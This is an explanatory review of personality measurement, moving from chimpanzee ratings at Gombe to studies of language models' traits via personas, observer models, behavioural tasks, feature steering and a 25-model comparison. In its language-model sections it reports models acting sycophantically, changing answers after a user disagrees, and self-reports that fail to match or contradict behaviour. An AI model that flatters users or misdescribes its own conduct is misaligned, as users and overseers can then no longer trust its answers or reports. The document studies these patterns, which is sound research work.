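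For the general factor to be substantive, every lower dimension would need to load sizeably on it, and the pattern of loadings would need to recur in new animals. The factor should also appear when different raters score different traits, and it should predict something measured separately from the ratings better than the narrower dimensions do.

Genes could provide independent evidence, because a rater's opinion can't change an animal's DNA. Researchers have linked higher-level dimensions of chimpanzee personality to variants of a vasopressin receptor gene, with different results in males and females. This hints that the broader dimensions are more than halo, though it doesn't show that one dimension covers all the others. The results also call for caution, because several links between single genes and human personality failed to replicate, as Weiss and Adams note in their review.

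### The Gombe ratings

The number and nature of the dimensions can also depend on the statistical method. In *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*, Weiss, Wilson and colleagues (2017) had 18 Tanzanian field assistants rate 128 wild chimpanzees in Tanzania. Some of the assistants had watched the animals for decades. They used a Swahili questionnaire of 24 items, each an adjective with a short explanation, and a scale from 1 to 7. Between two and nine assistants rated each chimpanzee.

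Weiss and colleagues dropped five items on which raters showed no agreement in at least one of the two communities, then analysed the other 19 in several ways. Factor analysis models unobserved causes of the correlations, whereas principal components analysis summarises the scores, including their error. Promax rotation allows the resulting dimensions to correlate, and varimax rotation keeps them uncorrelated.

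| Analysis | Dimensions | Rotation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | 6 | Promax | Four factors resembled known chimpanzee dimensions; average correlation between factors .24, highest .64 |
| Factor analysis | 6 | Varimax | Three factors differed somewhat from the promax version |
| Factor analysis | 4 | Promax | An impossible solution, with a loading of 1 or more |
| Factor analysis | 4 | Varimax | Factors that mixed several known dimensions |
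| Principal components | 6 | Promax | Average correlation .14, highest .40; one component had only a single item |
| Principal components | 6 | Varimax | One component had only a single item |
| Principal components | 4 | Either | Mixtures similar to those from factor analysis |

Weiss and colleagues tried six dimensions because earlier studies had found six, but parallel analysis suggested four. They scored the chimpanzees on the six dimensions from earlier research rather than on either set from their own analysis.

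The average correlations matter most for the general factor. With six factors the average is .24, not far below the human figure of .29. With six components it is .14, about the same as in King and Figueredo's zoo chimpanzees. Both averages come from the same ratings of the same chimpanzees, so the choice of method alone could lead to a modest general factor or almost none.

None of the solutions looks clearly evaluative. In the four-factor varimax solution, the first factor combined high dominance, agreeableness and openness with high neuroticism, and the last combined high agreeableness with low neuroticism. An evaluative factor should resemble the last factor but also include all the other desirable traits.

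The instability probably has several causes. With nineteen items, each of the six dimensions had only about three, which Weiss and colleagues consider a major reason. The ratings were also noisy. "Innovative" and "inventive", which mean nearly the same thing, correlated at only .22 in the larger community. On the six dimensions, a single rater's scores had a median reliability of .18 in that community and .22 in the smaller one. Averaging over the available raters raises these to about .40 and .62, by the standard formula.

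As at Leipzig Zoo, differences in how raters used the scale could even create a general factor, because Weiss and colleagues averaged the raw ratings and different chimpanzees had different raters. This would affect the agreeableness and openness scales most, because neither has a reverse-keyed item.

### Ratings from 1973 and 2010

The Gombe data also come close to a test with two methods. In 1973, seven researchers rated 24 of the same chimpanzees on the Emotions Profile Index, in which the rater must choose which of two emotions fits the animal better. Almost everything except the chimpanzees was different in the ratings that began in 2010, including the raters, their language and the questionnaire. The forced choice also limits halo, because a rater can't give an animal high scores on everything.

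The eight scales from 1973 and the six from 2010 give 48 correlations. Nine were significant and stronger than .4:

| 1973 scale | Correlated in 2010 with |
|---|---|
| Trustful | Agreeableness (positive) |
| Gregarious | Extraversion, openness and agreeableness (positive) |
| Timid | Dominance, extraversion and openness (negative) |
| Depressed | Agreeableness (negative) |
| Aggressive | Neuroticism (positive) |

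Weiss and colleagues call the convergent validity good and the discriminant validity excellent. The first judgement is reasonable, since nine results were significant when chance alone would produce only two or three, and several of the nine link scales with similar meanings. Any agreement between ratings made nearly 40 years apart is impressive.

The second judgement is too generous. With 24 animals, a correlation must be at least about .40 to reach significance, so the 39 nonsignificant correlations could include many moderate ones. If all 48 had a true strength of only .23, about nine would still be significant. Gregariousness and timidity each correlated with three dimensions, and Weiss and colleagues explained some of these correlations only after seeing them. If dominance counts as desirable, the nine significant correlations also fit an evaluative factor, because desirable scales go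 with desirable ones and undesirable with undesirable.

Other results fit an evaluative factor less well. Conscientiousness in 2010 had no significant correlation with any 1973 scale. Chimpanzees that were more aggressive in 1973 tended to score higher on dominance in 2010, with a correlation just below the .4 threshold, although a single good-or-bad dimension would put aggression at the opposite end from a desirable trait like dominance. Chimpanzees with poor self-control in 1973 were, if anything, very slightly more conscientious and less neurotic in 2010.

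Weiss and colleagues suggest that a researcher interested in boldness could add up scores for dominance, extraversion and openness and subtract conscientiousness. This dimension would be broad but not evaluative, since conscientiousness, a desirable trait, lowers the score. The macaque ratings show a similar pattern, in which conscientious monkeys were less open and less active.

Agreement between raters can be ambiguous, as the case of a female called Passion shows. In 1973, researchers rated her as unusually aggressive, distrustful and depressed, and less timid than other females. From 1975, she and her daughter killed and ate at least four infants. The 1973 raters could not have known about the killings, but the field assistants who rated her decades later may well have. Her reputation could have affected all their ratings of her, and in a sample of 24, one extreme animal can noticeably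 change a correlation.

The Gombe data are public and identify each rater by a code, so anyone could correlate different raters' scores for different traits. A high correlation could come from the chimpanzees themselves or from reputations that all the raters knew. Comparing ratings with recorded behaviour, as Uher and Asendorpf did, could help separate the two, and Gombe has decades of daily records of grooming, fighting and hunting. If the general factor is in the chimpanzees, it should predict several of these behaviours, including in records that observers made long before the ratings.

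## Language models given personas: questionnaires, observers and behavioural tasks

Language models, which are programs that have learned to predict text, can answer questionnaires about themselves, whereas the Gombe chimpanzees' scores all came from people's opinions of them. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence that a model's answers reflect separate traits, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers tested 18 models, none newer than 2024, and built a multitrait-multimethod matrix for each.

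### Fifty descriptions, 1,250 respondents

Calculating correlations requires respondents who differ, but a model asked the same question repeatedly tends to give much the same answer. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore put a short self-description, or persona, before each question and told the model to answer accordingly. They used 50 descriptions from an existing set of dialogues. One describes a person who loves mushroom ravioli, works in an animal shelter and has a mother who works at a bank. They combined each description with five ways of introducing the question and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents.

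Each respondent answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), two questionnaires on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). The model also answered 11 scales for related qualities, such as aggression and creativity. The researchers showed it one item at a time, without its earlier answers, and took its answer from the probabilities it gave to the options on the scale instead of having it write a reply.

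The test of discriminant validity compared each same-trait correlation between the questionnaires with the correlations between that trait and the other four, ignoring plus and minus signs. A model passed if its same-trait correlations were higher by at least .40 on average. This margin is larger than Campbell and Fiske required, but an average can hide a poor result for one trait. The table shows the averages for ten of the models. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

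| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | .05 | .29 | −.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | .00 | .03 | −.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .20 | .09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .44 | .15 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .55 | .28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| GPT-4o mini | .81 | .38 | .43 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | .48 |
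| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 | .51 |

Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, failed completely. In PaLM 62B, different traits correlated more strongly with each other than two measures of the same trait did. Larger instruction-tuned models generally did better than smaller ones. In Flan-PaLM 540B and Llama 2-Chat 70B, all five same-trait correlations were the highest in their row and column of the matrix, as Campbell and Fiske's second criterion requires. In Flan-PaLM 8B and Llama 2-Chat 7B, only three were.

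GPT-3.5 Turbo's same-trait correlation of .84 is slightly higher than GPT-4o mini's, but its different traits also correlate more strongly with each other, at .55 compared with .38. Ranking the two models by same-trait correlation alone would therefore wrongly put GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead.

Even the best language models have a high baseline correlation between different traits. Under the simple statistical model used for the rat data, GPT-4o has a general share of about .42 and a trait share of about .48, so nearly half of its same-trait agreement is not specific to the trait. In Digman's human data, the Big Five correlated .29 on average, even though those correlations were within one method and so usually higher than correlations between methods. The five traits therefore seem to overlap more in these simulated respondents than in people.

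The averages don't show whether the overlap is evaluative, because they ignore signs. An evaluative factor would make the four desirable traits correlate positively with each other and negatively with neuroticism. Serapio-García and colleagues have made the responses public, so anyone could check for this pattern. In their exploratory factor analysis, more than 72% of the items loaded on the expected trait for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. But they set the number of factors to five in advance and kept the factors uncorrelated, so this analysis could hardly have revealed a general factor.

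### Personas that name the traits

The 11 related scales gave further support. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement and .73 with valuing conformity. Serapio-García and colleagues counted a correlation as good if it was at least as strong as in people. This rule is too generous, because a general factor would also raise correlations above the human level. The researchers also compared each trait only with the scales chosen for it, so the results don't show whether conscientiousness predicted creativity just as well.

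A second experiment provides better evidence of separate traits. The researchers added trait adjectives to the personas at nine levels, ranging, for example, from "extremely introverted" to "extremely extraverted". In Flan-PaLM 540B, moving one trait from the lowest level to the highest changed its typical score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Scores for the other traits changed much less, although conscientiousness and neuroticism shifted somewhat.

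They then set all five traits at once, each to extremely high or extremely low, in all 32 combinations. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still shifted each trait by at least 2.5 points on average, while Flan-PaLM 8B could move agreeableness only from 2.88 to 3.52. The larger models clearly distinguish the five traits as concepts, since a model whose answers reflected only good versus bad could not portray someone conscientious but disagreeable.

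To test whether this carries over to what a model writes, Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts in the character of each of these personas. A program called Apply Magic Sauce then estimated personality from the posts. The estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores for the same trait at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

This method is more independent than a second questionnaire, but the personas limit what it shows. If the prompt describes someone as extremely talkative, the model will agree that it is talkative and write talkative posts, because it follows the same instruction both times. There is also no cross-trait figure to compare with the .67. Posts by personas with very low neuroticism contained many words such as "happy" and "wonderful", while those with very high neuroticism contained words such as "hate" and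 "depressed". If the program also scores cheerful writing as agreeable and extraverted, the scores for different traits could agree quite well too.

### Related questionnaires and invented respondents

Serapio-García and colleagues added the posts because they recognised that comparing questionnaires with each other could inflate agreement. The two Big Five questionnaires are close to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum, because the same model answered both in the same format and their items often describe similar conduct. The researchers also reused each combination of persona and wording across the questionnaires, so some of the agreement may come from the wording. If one way of presenting the scale led a model to choose higher numbers, it could affect both sets of scores. Averaging each persona's scores over the 25 wordings would reduce this problem but leave 50 respondents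 rather than 1,250.

The other limit concerns what varies. Write a model's score on one trait as

$$X_{mp} = A_m + B_{mp}$$

where $A_m$ is the average score of model $m$ over all personas, and $B_{mp}$ is how far persona $p$ moves the score from that average. A correlation calculated within one model depends only on $B$, because $A$ is the same for every respondent. Differences among models depend on $A$.

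Suppose two models answer for the same 50 personas, and within each model the personas' extraversion and agreeableness scores have zero correlation. If the first model averages 4.2 on extraversion and 4.5 on agreeableness, and the second averages 3.1 and 3.3, the more extraverted model is still the more agreeable one. There was a similar problem with the apes at Leipzig Zoo, since differences among the four species need not match differences among the animals within a species.

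The correlations within a model also depend on which personas the researchers choose. In the 32 combinations of high and low traits, the intended traits were uncorrelated by design. With the 50 everyday descriptions, different traits correlated at around .40 even in the best models. The matrices therefore show how a model portrays a particular set of personas. Finding a trait of the model itself requires comparing many models, as a later study of 25 models did.

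Treating models without personas as individuals also has problems. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) describes models that agreed with opposite items, accepting that they were both extroverts and introverts. It also found that a revised version of the BFI was not measurement invariant between people and models, meaning that its items did not relate to the traits in the same way in both groups.

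### Observers that converse with the model

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) adapted questionnaires filled in by someone other than the subject to language models. They created 100 subjects by giving GPT-4o a name, an age, a gender and adjectives expressing a level from 1 to 6 on each of the Big Five traits. Each subject had 15 observers, also played by GPT-4o, who were its friends, relatives or colleagues. Each observer acted out five everyday scenes in conversation with the subject, then rated it on a 50-item questionnaire without having seen the adjectives. The observers were model judges, which are language models that rate the output of other language models.

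| Rank correlation | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned level and self-report | .97 | .95 | .95 | .94 | .93 |
| Assigned level and observers | .55 | .85 | .84 | .84 | .86 |
| Human raters and self-report | −.25 | .47 | .79 | .63 | .22 |
| Human raters and observers | .48 | .43 | .76 | .85 | .42 |

The self-reports nearly matched the assigned levels, which is not surprising because the adjectives were in the prompt. The observers' average ratings also followed the assigned levels closely, except for openness, and adding observers beyond five to seven made little difference. So observers could detect the personas from conversation without reading the instructions.

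Huang and Hadfi also had people rate subjects from the dialogues. They conclude that observers' ratings agree better with human ratings than self-reports do. But they had only 16 human ratings, and a correlation of .48 in a sample of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about −.02 to .79. The difference is clearest in average scores, where observers rated subjects .91 points more agreeable than the subjects rated themselves. The human ratings were closer to the observers' scores.

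For example, Huang and Hadfi gave a subject called Ethan the lowest level of agreeableness. He rated his own agreeableness at 1.7, but his observers rated it at 3.0. When his mentor asked for advice about resources, he was unenthusiastic but polite, and he apologised for not being more helpful. Huang and Hadfi speculate that training models to suit users' preferences has biased the models' self-reports. They also suggest that the self-reports follow the adjectives in the prompt and may not reflect how the subject behaves.

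The reported correlations always link scores for the same trait, so they can't show whether the observers distinguished the traits or formed one general impression (a halo effect). This design could test for halo unusually well, because the researchers know which trait levels they assigned. If they assigned the traits independently, they could correlate the assigned level of agreeableness with observers' ratings of conscientiousness. A positive correlation would mean either that the subject behaved more conscientiously when it was meant to be agreeable, or that the observers' impression of one trait affected their ratings of the other. Human ratings would not settle which, since people may have the same bias, but counts of specific acts in the dialogues could.

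### From answers to behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' self-reports predict what they do in tasks from psychology. It first examined the effect of training by comparing six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models answered the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (the ability to control oneself and pursue goals). They were given ordinary system prompts, such as an instruction to be a helpful assistant, rather than personas.

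The tuned models were more open and agreeable and less neurotic than the base models, a shift consistent with social desirability bias. Their traits were also more closely related to one another. In tuned models, higher self-regulation went with higher openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and with lower neuroticism, whereas in base models it was significantly related only to conscientiousness and agreeableness.

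Han and colleagues describe this as a more coherent personality, mostly in line with research on people. A general evaluative factor would also produce this pattern. Of the five traits, extraversion had the strongest link with self-regulation, even though studies of people give mixed results for that trait. This makes the evaluative explanation somewhat more plausible, but the evidence is limited. The analysis related each trait only to self-regulation, so it did not show whether the Big Five also became more closely correlated with each other, and the many repeated answers came from only six models of each kind.

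Han and colleagues then gave 12 tuned models four tasks, which produced five scores. The table shows which self-reported traits significantly predicted each score across all the models, and whether the direction was the one the researchers expected from studies of people.

| Score | What the model did | Significant predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card would end the game | None |
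| Stereotyping | Assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to social groups | Openness (as expected); self-regulation (effect close to zero) |
| Inconsistency | Stated its confidence in an answer, then stated it again on review | Agreeableness (as expected); neuroticism (opposite) |
| Overconfidence | Stated more confidence than its accuracy justified | Self-regulation (as expected); conscientiousness (opposite) |
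| Sycophancy | Changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed | Openness (as expected); neuroticism (opposite); conscientiousness (no clear expectation) |

The traits predicted the tasks they should relate to no better than they predicted other tasks. Agreeableness, which should predict sycophancy, did not do so across all the models, although three other traits did. Higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy in large models and less in small ones. Extraversion, which should predict risk-taking, predicted none of the five scores. Self-regulation should reduce risk-taking, but its effect was almost exactly zero.

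Han and colleagues broke the results down by model size and family, and found that about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were significant. Only 52% of those were in the direction expected from people, which is about the rate expected by chance. Of the 12 models, only Qwen3 235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

Chance alone would make only about 5% of the links significant, so these results do not show that the self-reports are unrelated to behaviour. Repeated runs of the same few models may have produced some of the excess over 5%, but models could also have traits that are organised differently from human ones. A single evaluative dimension does not explain the links either, because models with higher conscientiousness were less sycophantic but more overconfident, and models with higher neuroticism were also less sycophantic.

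Han and colleagues next used personas to try to change behaviour. They described the model as agreeable in one experiment and as self-regulated in another, using three ways of writing the prompt. The agreeable persona sharply raised self-reported agreeableness under all three, but its effect on sycophancy was small and inconsistent, though significant for at least one prompt. The self-regulated persona had no significant effect on risk-taking.

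The self-regulated persona was also poorly targeted, showing up more strongly in self-reported conscientiousness than in self-regulation. Han and colleagues add that it lowered agreeableness and openness. This would count against a general evaluative factor, since a flattering persona should raise every desirable trait. But their statistical model used all six traits together to predict whether the persona was present. In such a model, a trait can have a negative weight even when its score rises, because it rises less than expected from the other traits.

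### Asking about the behaviour itself

Several of the same researchers have since partly defended self-reports. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that questions about the Big Five were the wrong ones to ask, because broad traits predict specific acts only weakly even in people, with correlations rarely above about .20. The earlier study also presented the questions and the tasks in separate conversations.

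They therefore used the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape a person's intentions, and those intentions predict behaviour. Its questions specify the behaviour and the setting. For the card task, for example, a model rated its intention to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

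Eleven models answered these questions and then did the corresponding task in the same conversation. Their answers correlated with their behaviour at .67 for honesty, .47 for sycophancy and .22 for the card task. The strongest Big Five correlations on the same tasks were only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, three were significant, fewer than expected by chance.

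In the fourth task, on implicit bias, the correlation was −.59. When models expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, their answers tended to be more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected self-reports to fail here, since people's stated and implicit attitudes also diverge, and they count the negative result as support for their theory. It is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use self-reports to choose a safe model. Results also varied greatly between models, with an average correlation over all four tasks of .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

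When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour persisted for implicit bias and honesty but largely disappeared for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that a model asked to evaluate a behaviour tends to adopt it. The questionnaire may therefore have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to predict. Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but behaviour still did not match the self-reports.

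The behaviour itself was almost perfectly repeatable across conversations for implicit bias, partly repeatable for honesty and not repeatable at all for sycophancy. Nothing can predict a score with no reliability, by Tryon's rule, so the failure to predict sycophancy is weak evidence about the quality of the questions. Sycophancy was not a trait in this task, because a trait would have lasted from one conversation to the next.

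Kocielnik and colleagues make a good case that specific questions predict behaviour better than broad ones, but a weaker one that models' self-reports predict behaviour as well as people's do. Their correlations come from changes within a model as they varied its settings, system prompt and questionnaire version, whereas the human figure of .47 comes from differences among people. A model could report more caution whenever it takes fewer cards, and still take more cards than another model that reports less caution. Their design also pairs each set of questions with its own task, so it doesn't show how well the questions predict behaviour on other tasks. Discriminant validity would require the intention to be careful with cards to predict card choices better than it predicts, say, honesty.

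### Changing traits inside the model

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that current models may not encode broad human traits strongly enough for the traits to show in specific tasks. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) reported contrary evidence the following month in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They looked for traits in the internal activity of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and then tested whether changing that activity changes behaviour.

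They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of the Big Five, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, one high on the trait and one low, and looked for features that were active for one kind of reaction but not the other. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. After they reworded every reaction, it was active in 349 and 20, so it was not just responding to particular words. The feature for openness distinguished the two kinds of reaction less well, at 208 and 113 after rewording.

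They then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model advised users in a separate set of situations. They report that its choices moved toward the high or low end of the trait as intended, and its answers stayed coherent. The same changes both helped and harmed its performance in tests of social ability, in ways they consider consistent with research on human personality.

If this holds up, at least one model contains something that corresponds to broad traits and affects behaviour in many situations. This counts against the idea that models don't encode such traits, but not against the main finding of Kocielnik and colleagues. A feature can influence behaviour without influencing a model's answers about itself, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether self-reports predicted behaviour. Forcing a feature up or down may also have effects that its ordinary variation is too small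 to produce. And because Zhang and colleagues studied only one model, their results can't show whether models differ on these features.

The choice of features was partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues selected a feature only if changing it produced the intended behaviour in answer to at least one test question. They did, however, confirm the effect in new situations. Their pairs of reactions may also differ in how good they sound. For agreeableness, the chosen feature responded to expressions of empathy and compassion, which most people approve of. Although each trait had a different feature, there could still be a shared evaluative effect, because several features could all make the model behave better or worse.

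Steering could test this with a five-by-five table whose rows are the altered features and whose columns are the measured traits. If the traits are separate, each feature should change its own trait much more than the other four. If the features are evaluative, strengthening the agreeableness feature should also make the model more conscientious and less neurotic. Using pairs of reactions that differ in a trait but are equally admirable, such as bold and cautious responses to the same danger, would make the test stricter.

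## Twenty-five language models measured by self-report, raters and text counts

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared 25 models without personas, rather than using persona prompts or altered features to vary the behaviour of a single model. The models came from 17 developers and included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen available in early 2026. Contreras collected four kinds of score for each model: its answers about itself, ratings by people, ratings by model judges, and counts of features in its writing.

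Han and colleagues had asked models questions written for people, so the link they found between answers and behaviour may have been weak just because the questions did not suit language models. Contreras therefore wrote new items about how models behave. For each of 12 planned dimensions, such as sycophancy, refusal, hedging and apologising, he wrote 20 direct items and five scenario items. A direct item is a statement that the model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". A scenario item describes a user's request and asks which of four replies the model would most likely give. Each model answered all 240 direct and 60 scenario items 30 times, with every question in a new conversation.

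### The five factors

Contreras ran a factor analysis on the direct items. His preregistered rule for choosing the number of factors gave 19, but he judged many of these too small to interpret. He compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five, which together explained 31.2% of the variance. He kept the 100 items that loaded clearly on one factor.

The table gives his description of each factor and the statement that human raters and model judges later used to score it.

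| Factor | Items | Description | What raters judged about a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapting to the user, with structure, enthusiasm and rapport | It addressed the user's specific situation and was not generic |
| Deference | 26 | Treating the user's instructions and framing as fixed, and withholding judgement | It deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgement |
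| Guardedness | 16 | Refusing, warning and being cautious about ambiguous requests | It held back from fully engaging |
| Boldness | 10 | Being original and committing to clear answers | It took an original approach, not a conventional one |
| Verbosity | 19 | Adding disclaimers, introductions, caveats and offers of more help | It gave more information than the user asked for |

The same factors appeared in the first 15 runs and the last 15, with nearly identical loadings. Both halves contain the same 25 models, so this shows that the models answer consistently, but not that another 25 would produce the same factors. Leaving out one developer at a time usually changed little, but without OpenAI's four models the Verbosity factor was only loosely similar to the original (.61, where 1 means the same pattern of loadings). A confirmatory model in which each item belonged to a single factor fitted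 poorly, with a fit index of .53, below the minimum of .90 that Contreras had set.

The 29 items Contreras kept for Responsiveness, the broadest factor, do not match his description of it very well. He says the factor draws on 11 of the 12 planned dimensions and resembles the helpful assistant that developers train models to be, which makes it an obvious candidate for a general evaluative factor. But the items come from only seven of those dimensions, and most concern how far a model goes beyond what the user asked. The statements about enthusiasm, encouragement and well-organised answers are mostly in the Deference scale, where agreeing with them lowers the score.

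### Traits or a tendency to disagree?

The direction of the items causes a more serious problem. Contreras worded about half of the direct items in reverse, but the items he kept for each factor all count in the same direction. A model scores high on Responsiveness or Deference by disagreeing with every item, and high on Guardedness, Boldness or Verbosity by agreeing with every item. For example, a model raises its Responsiveness score by disagreeing both with an item about following instructions exactly and with one about treating them as only a starting point.

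A model that tends to disagree with whatever it reads would therefore look responsive, deferential, unguarded, conventional and brief. If models differ in this response bias, Responsiveness and Deference should correlate positively with each other and negatively with the other three traits, which should correlate positively among themselves. The three strongest correlations that Contreras reports fit this pattern: −.64 between Deference and Guardedness, −.63 between Responsiveness and Boldness, and .43 between Responsiveness and Deference. The other seven, calculated from the standardized scores he publishes for each model, are weaker (.09 to .28 in absolute value) but also have the expected signs.

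Models with high Responsiveness tend to have high Deference, and models with high Guardedness tend to have low Deference. An evaluative factor would produce the opposite pattern. If models mainly rated themselves as good assistants, Deference would be lower in models with high Responsiveness and higher in models with high Guardedness, since Deference and Guardedness are both faults.

Real differences between models could also produce these signs. In the factor analysis, the factors correlate at no more than .38 and mostly do not follow the pattern, so the bias may enter mainly when a model's answers to many items are averaged into a scale. Contreras reports that the items he wrote in forward and reverse directions differ by at most .22 points within a factor, but this does not rule out the bias, because both groups count in the same direction.

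The Deference scale shows a clearer sign of evaluation. All 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98, so each model's average agreement with the scale's 26 statements was between 4.02 and 4.99 out of 5. Many of these statements describe flattering behavior, such as giving balanced assessments and acknowledging errors directly. Social desirability bias could explain why every model agreed so strongly, though not necessarily why some agreed more than others.

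### People, judges and word counts

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 prompts, four for each factor, in the style of casual messages. In one, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, and in another, the user asks when the Roman Empire fell. Each model answered every prompt five times, which gave 2,500 replies.

Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies, but none rated a model from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and most of these replies had at least two human raters. Both groups scored each reply they rated on all five factors. Contreras also counted words, formatting marks, exclamation marks, disclaimers, offers of further help and phrases typical of refusals.

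Human raters and judges agreed fairly well about the models, with an average same-trait correlation of .51. The models' self-reports correlated on average only .09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18) and .13 with the judges' ratings.

| | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and people | Corrected for unreliability | People and judges, same 300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
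| Responsiveness | .47 | .18 | .26 | .62 |
| Deference | .31 | −.10 | −.18 | .38 |
| Boldness | .50 | .10 | .14 | .57 |
| Guardedness | .62 | −.14 | −.18 | .78 |
| Verbosity | .31 | .40 | .71 | .53 |

The values in the last column are somewhat too high, because Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores. Across all 2,500 replies, the correlation between the judges' and people's scores for Guardedness was .63, not .78.

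The human ratings were noisy, but correcting for this suggests that noise doesn't explain most of their weak agreement with self-reports. The correction raises the correlation for Responsiveness only from .18 to .26, and the correlation for Guardedness, the factor that people rated most reliably, stays slightly negative. The corrected figures are very uncertain, with intervals from about −.34 to .79 for Responsiveness and −.65 to .35 for Guardedness. The study therefore shows that agreement is low on average over the five factors, but it could have missed moderate agreement on any one of them.

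Verbosity is the main exception. Its correlation of .40 is not significant with 25 models, but it is 71% of the highest value that such noisy ratings allow. When Contreras analysed each prompt separately, self-reported Verbosity correlated positively with human ratings on 13 of the 20 prompts, with an average correlation of .22 ($p$ = .008).

But much of this depends on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano described itself as by far the least verbose, 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and people also gave it the lowest Verbosity ratings. In the published standardized scores, self-reports and people's ratings of Verbosity correlate at about .35 with GPT-5.4 Nano and .11 without it. Self-reported Verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12), though it predicted offers of further help somewhat better (.35).

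The other exception is Responsiveness, for which self-reports correlated with judges' ratings at .53. Contreras treats this as a warning about validating one automated measure against another. If a developer had used only model judges, the self-reports would have seemed to describe behaviour reasonably well.

He also sees a bias in how judges rate Verbosity, because their ratings correlated with word count at .87 and people's at only .44. But the human ratings had a reliability of only .31, which limited their correlation with any other measure to about .56. Corrected for this, the human figure is about .79. The people also rated only 300 replies, while the judges' scores and the word counts came from all 2,500. So people and judges may rely on length to a similar extent.

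### Direct and scenario items

The scenario items test convergence without raters. For each of the 12 planned dimensions, Contreras correlated the models' scores on the direct items with their scores on the scenario items. The average correlation was −.067. For example, models that scored high on the direct items about apologising were no more likely than others to choose the apologetic replies in the scenarios.

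This result is hard to reconcile with lasting traits that models can report. Both formats ask a model about itself, so they should agree with each other more than self-reports agree with outside ratings. A tendency to agree with items can't explain the result either, since about half of the direct items for each planned dimension were reverse-keyed, so the bias should mostly cancel out.

The scenario scores might have failed to match the direct items because they were unreliable. Each dimension had only five scenarios, all on different subjects, and a model's choice may depend more on the subject than on the trait. Contreras does not report how well the five agree with each other. If they hardly agree, the scenario score measures nothing in particular, and its failure to match the direct items is weak evidence about those items. Contreras thinks the two formats involve different response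 processes, and used only the direct items in the rest of the study.

### One common factor for three methods

For Responsiveness, judges' ratings agreed with both self-reports (.53) and people's ratings (.59), but self-reports hardly agreed with people's ratings (.18). Contreras tested whether one trait could produce all three figures.

Suppose that a single factor is the only thing the three sets of scores have in common. Let its loadings be $a$ for self-reports, $b$ for judges and $c$ for people, none of them negative. The correlation between two sets of scores is then the product of their loadings:

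$$r_{\text{self,judge}} = ab \qquad r_{\text{judge,people}} = bc \qquad r_{\text{self,people}} = ac$$

Multiplying the first two gives $ab^2c$, or $b^2$ times the third. A loading cannot exceed 1, so $b^2$ cannot either, and therefore

$$r_{\text{self,people}} \geq r_{\text{self,judge}} \times r_{\text{judge,people}}$$

For Responsiveness, the right-hand side is about .32 before rounding, but the observed correlation is .18. To fit all three figures, $b^2$ would have to be about 1.75, which is impossible. Taken at face value, the figures mean that self-reports and judges share something that people's ratings lack.

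This is a better test than comparing .53 with .18 directly, because noise in the human ratings lowers both sides of the inequality in the same proportion. The direct comparison is significant ($p$ = .042), but it would not be after correcting for tests of five factors. It is also biased against the human ratings, which are less reliable than the judges'.

But the inequality holds for the true correlations, which 25 models estimate only roughly. The shortfall is .14, with a 95% confidence interval from a shortfall of .36 to a surplus of .07, so a single factor remains possible. If the shortfall stayed at .14, the interval would exclude zero with about 60 models, or more if some were closely related. An earlier version of the paper reported that the data ruled out a single factor. Contreras then found that he had averaged items keyed in opposite directions, and the corrected scores no longer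 support that claim.

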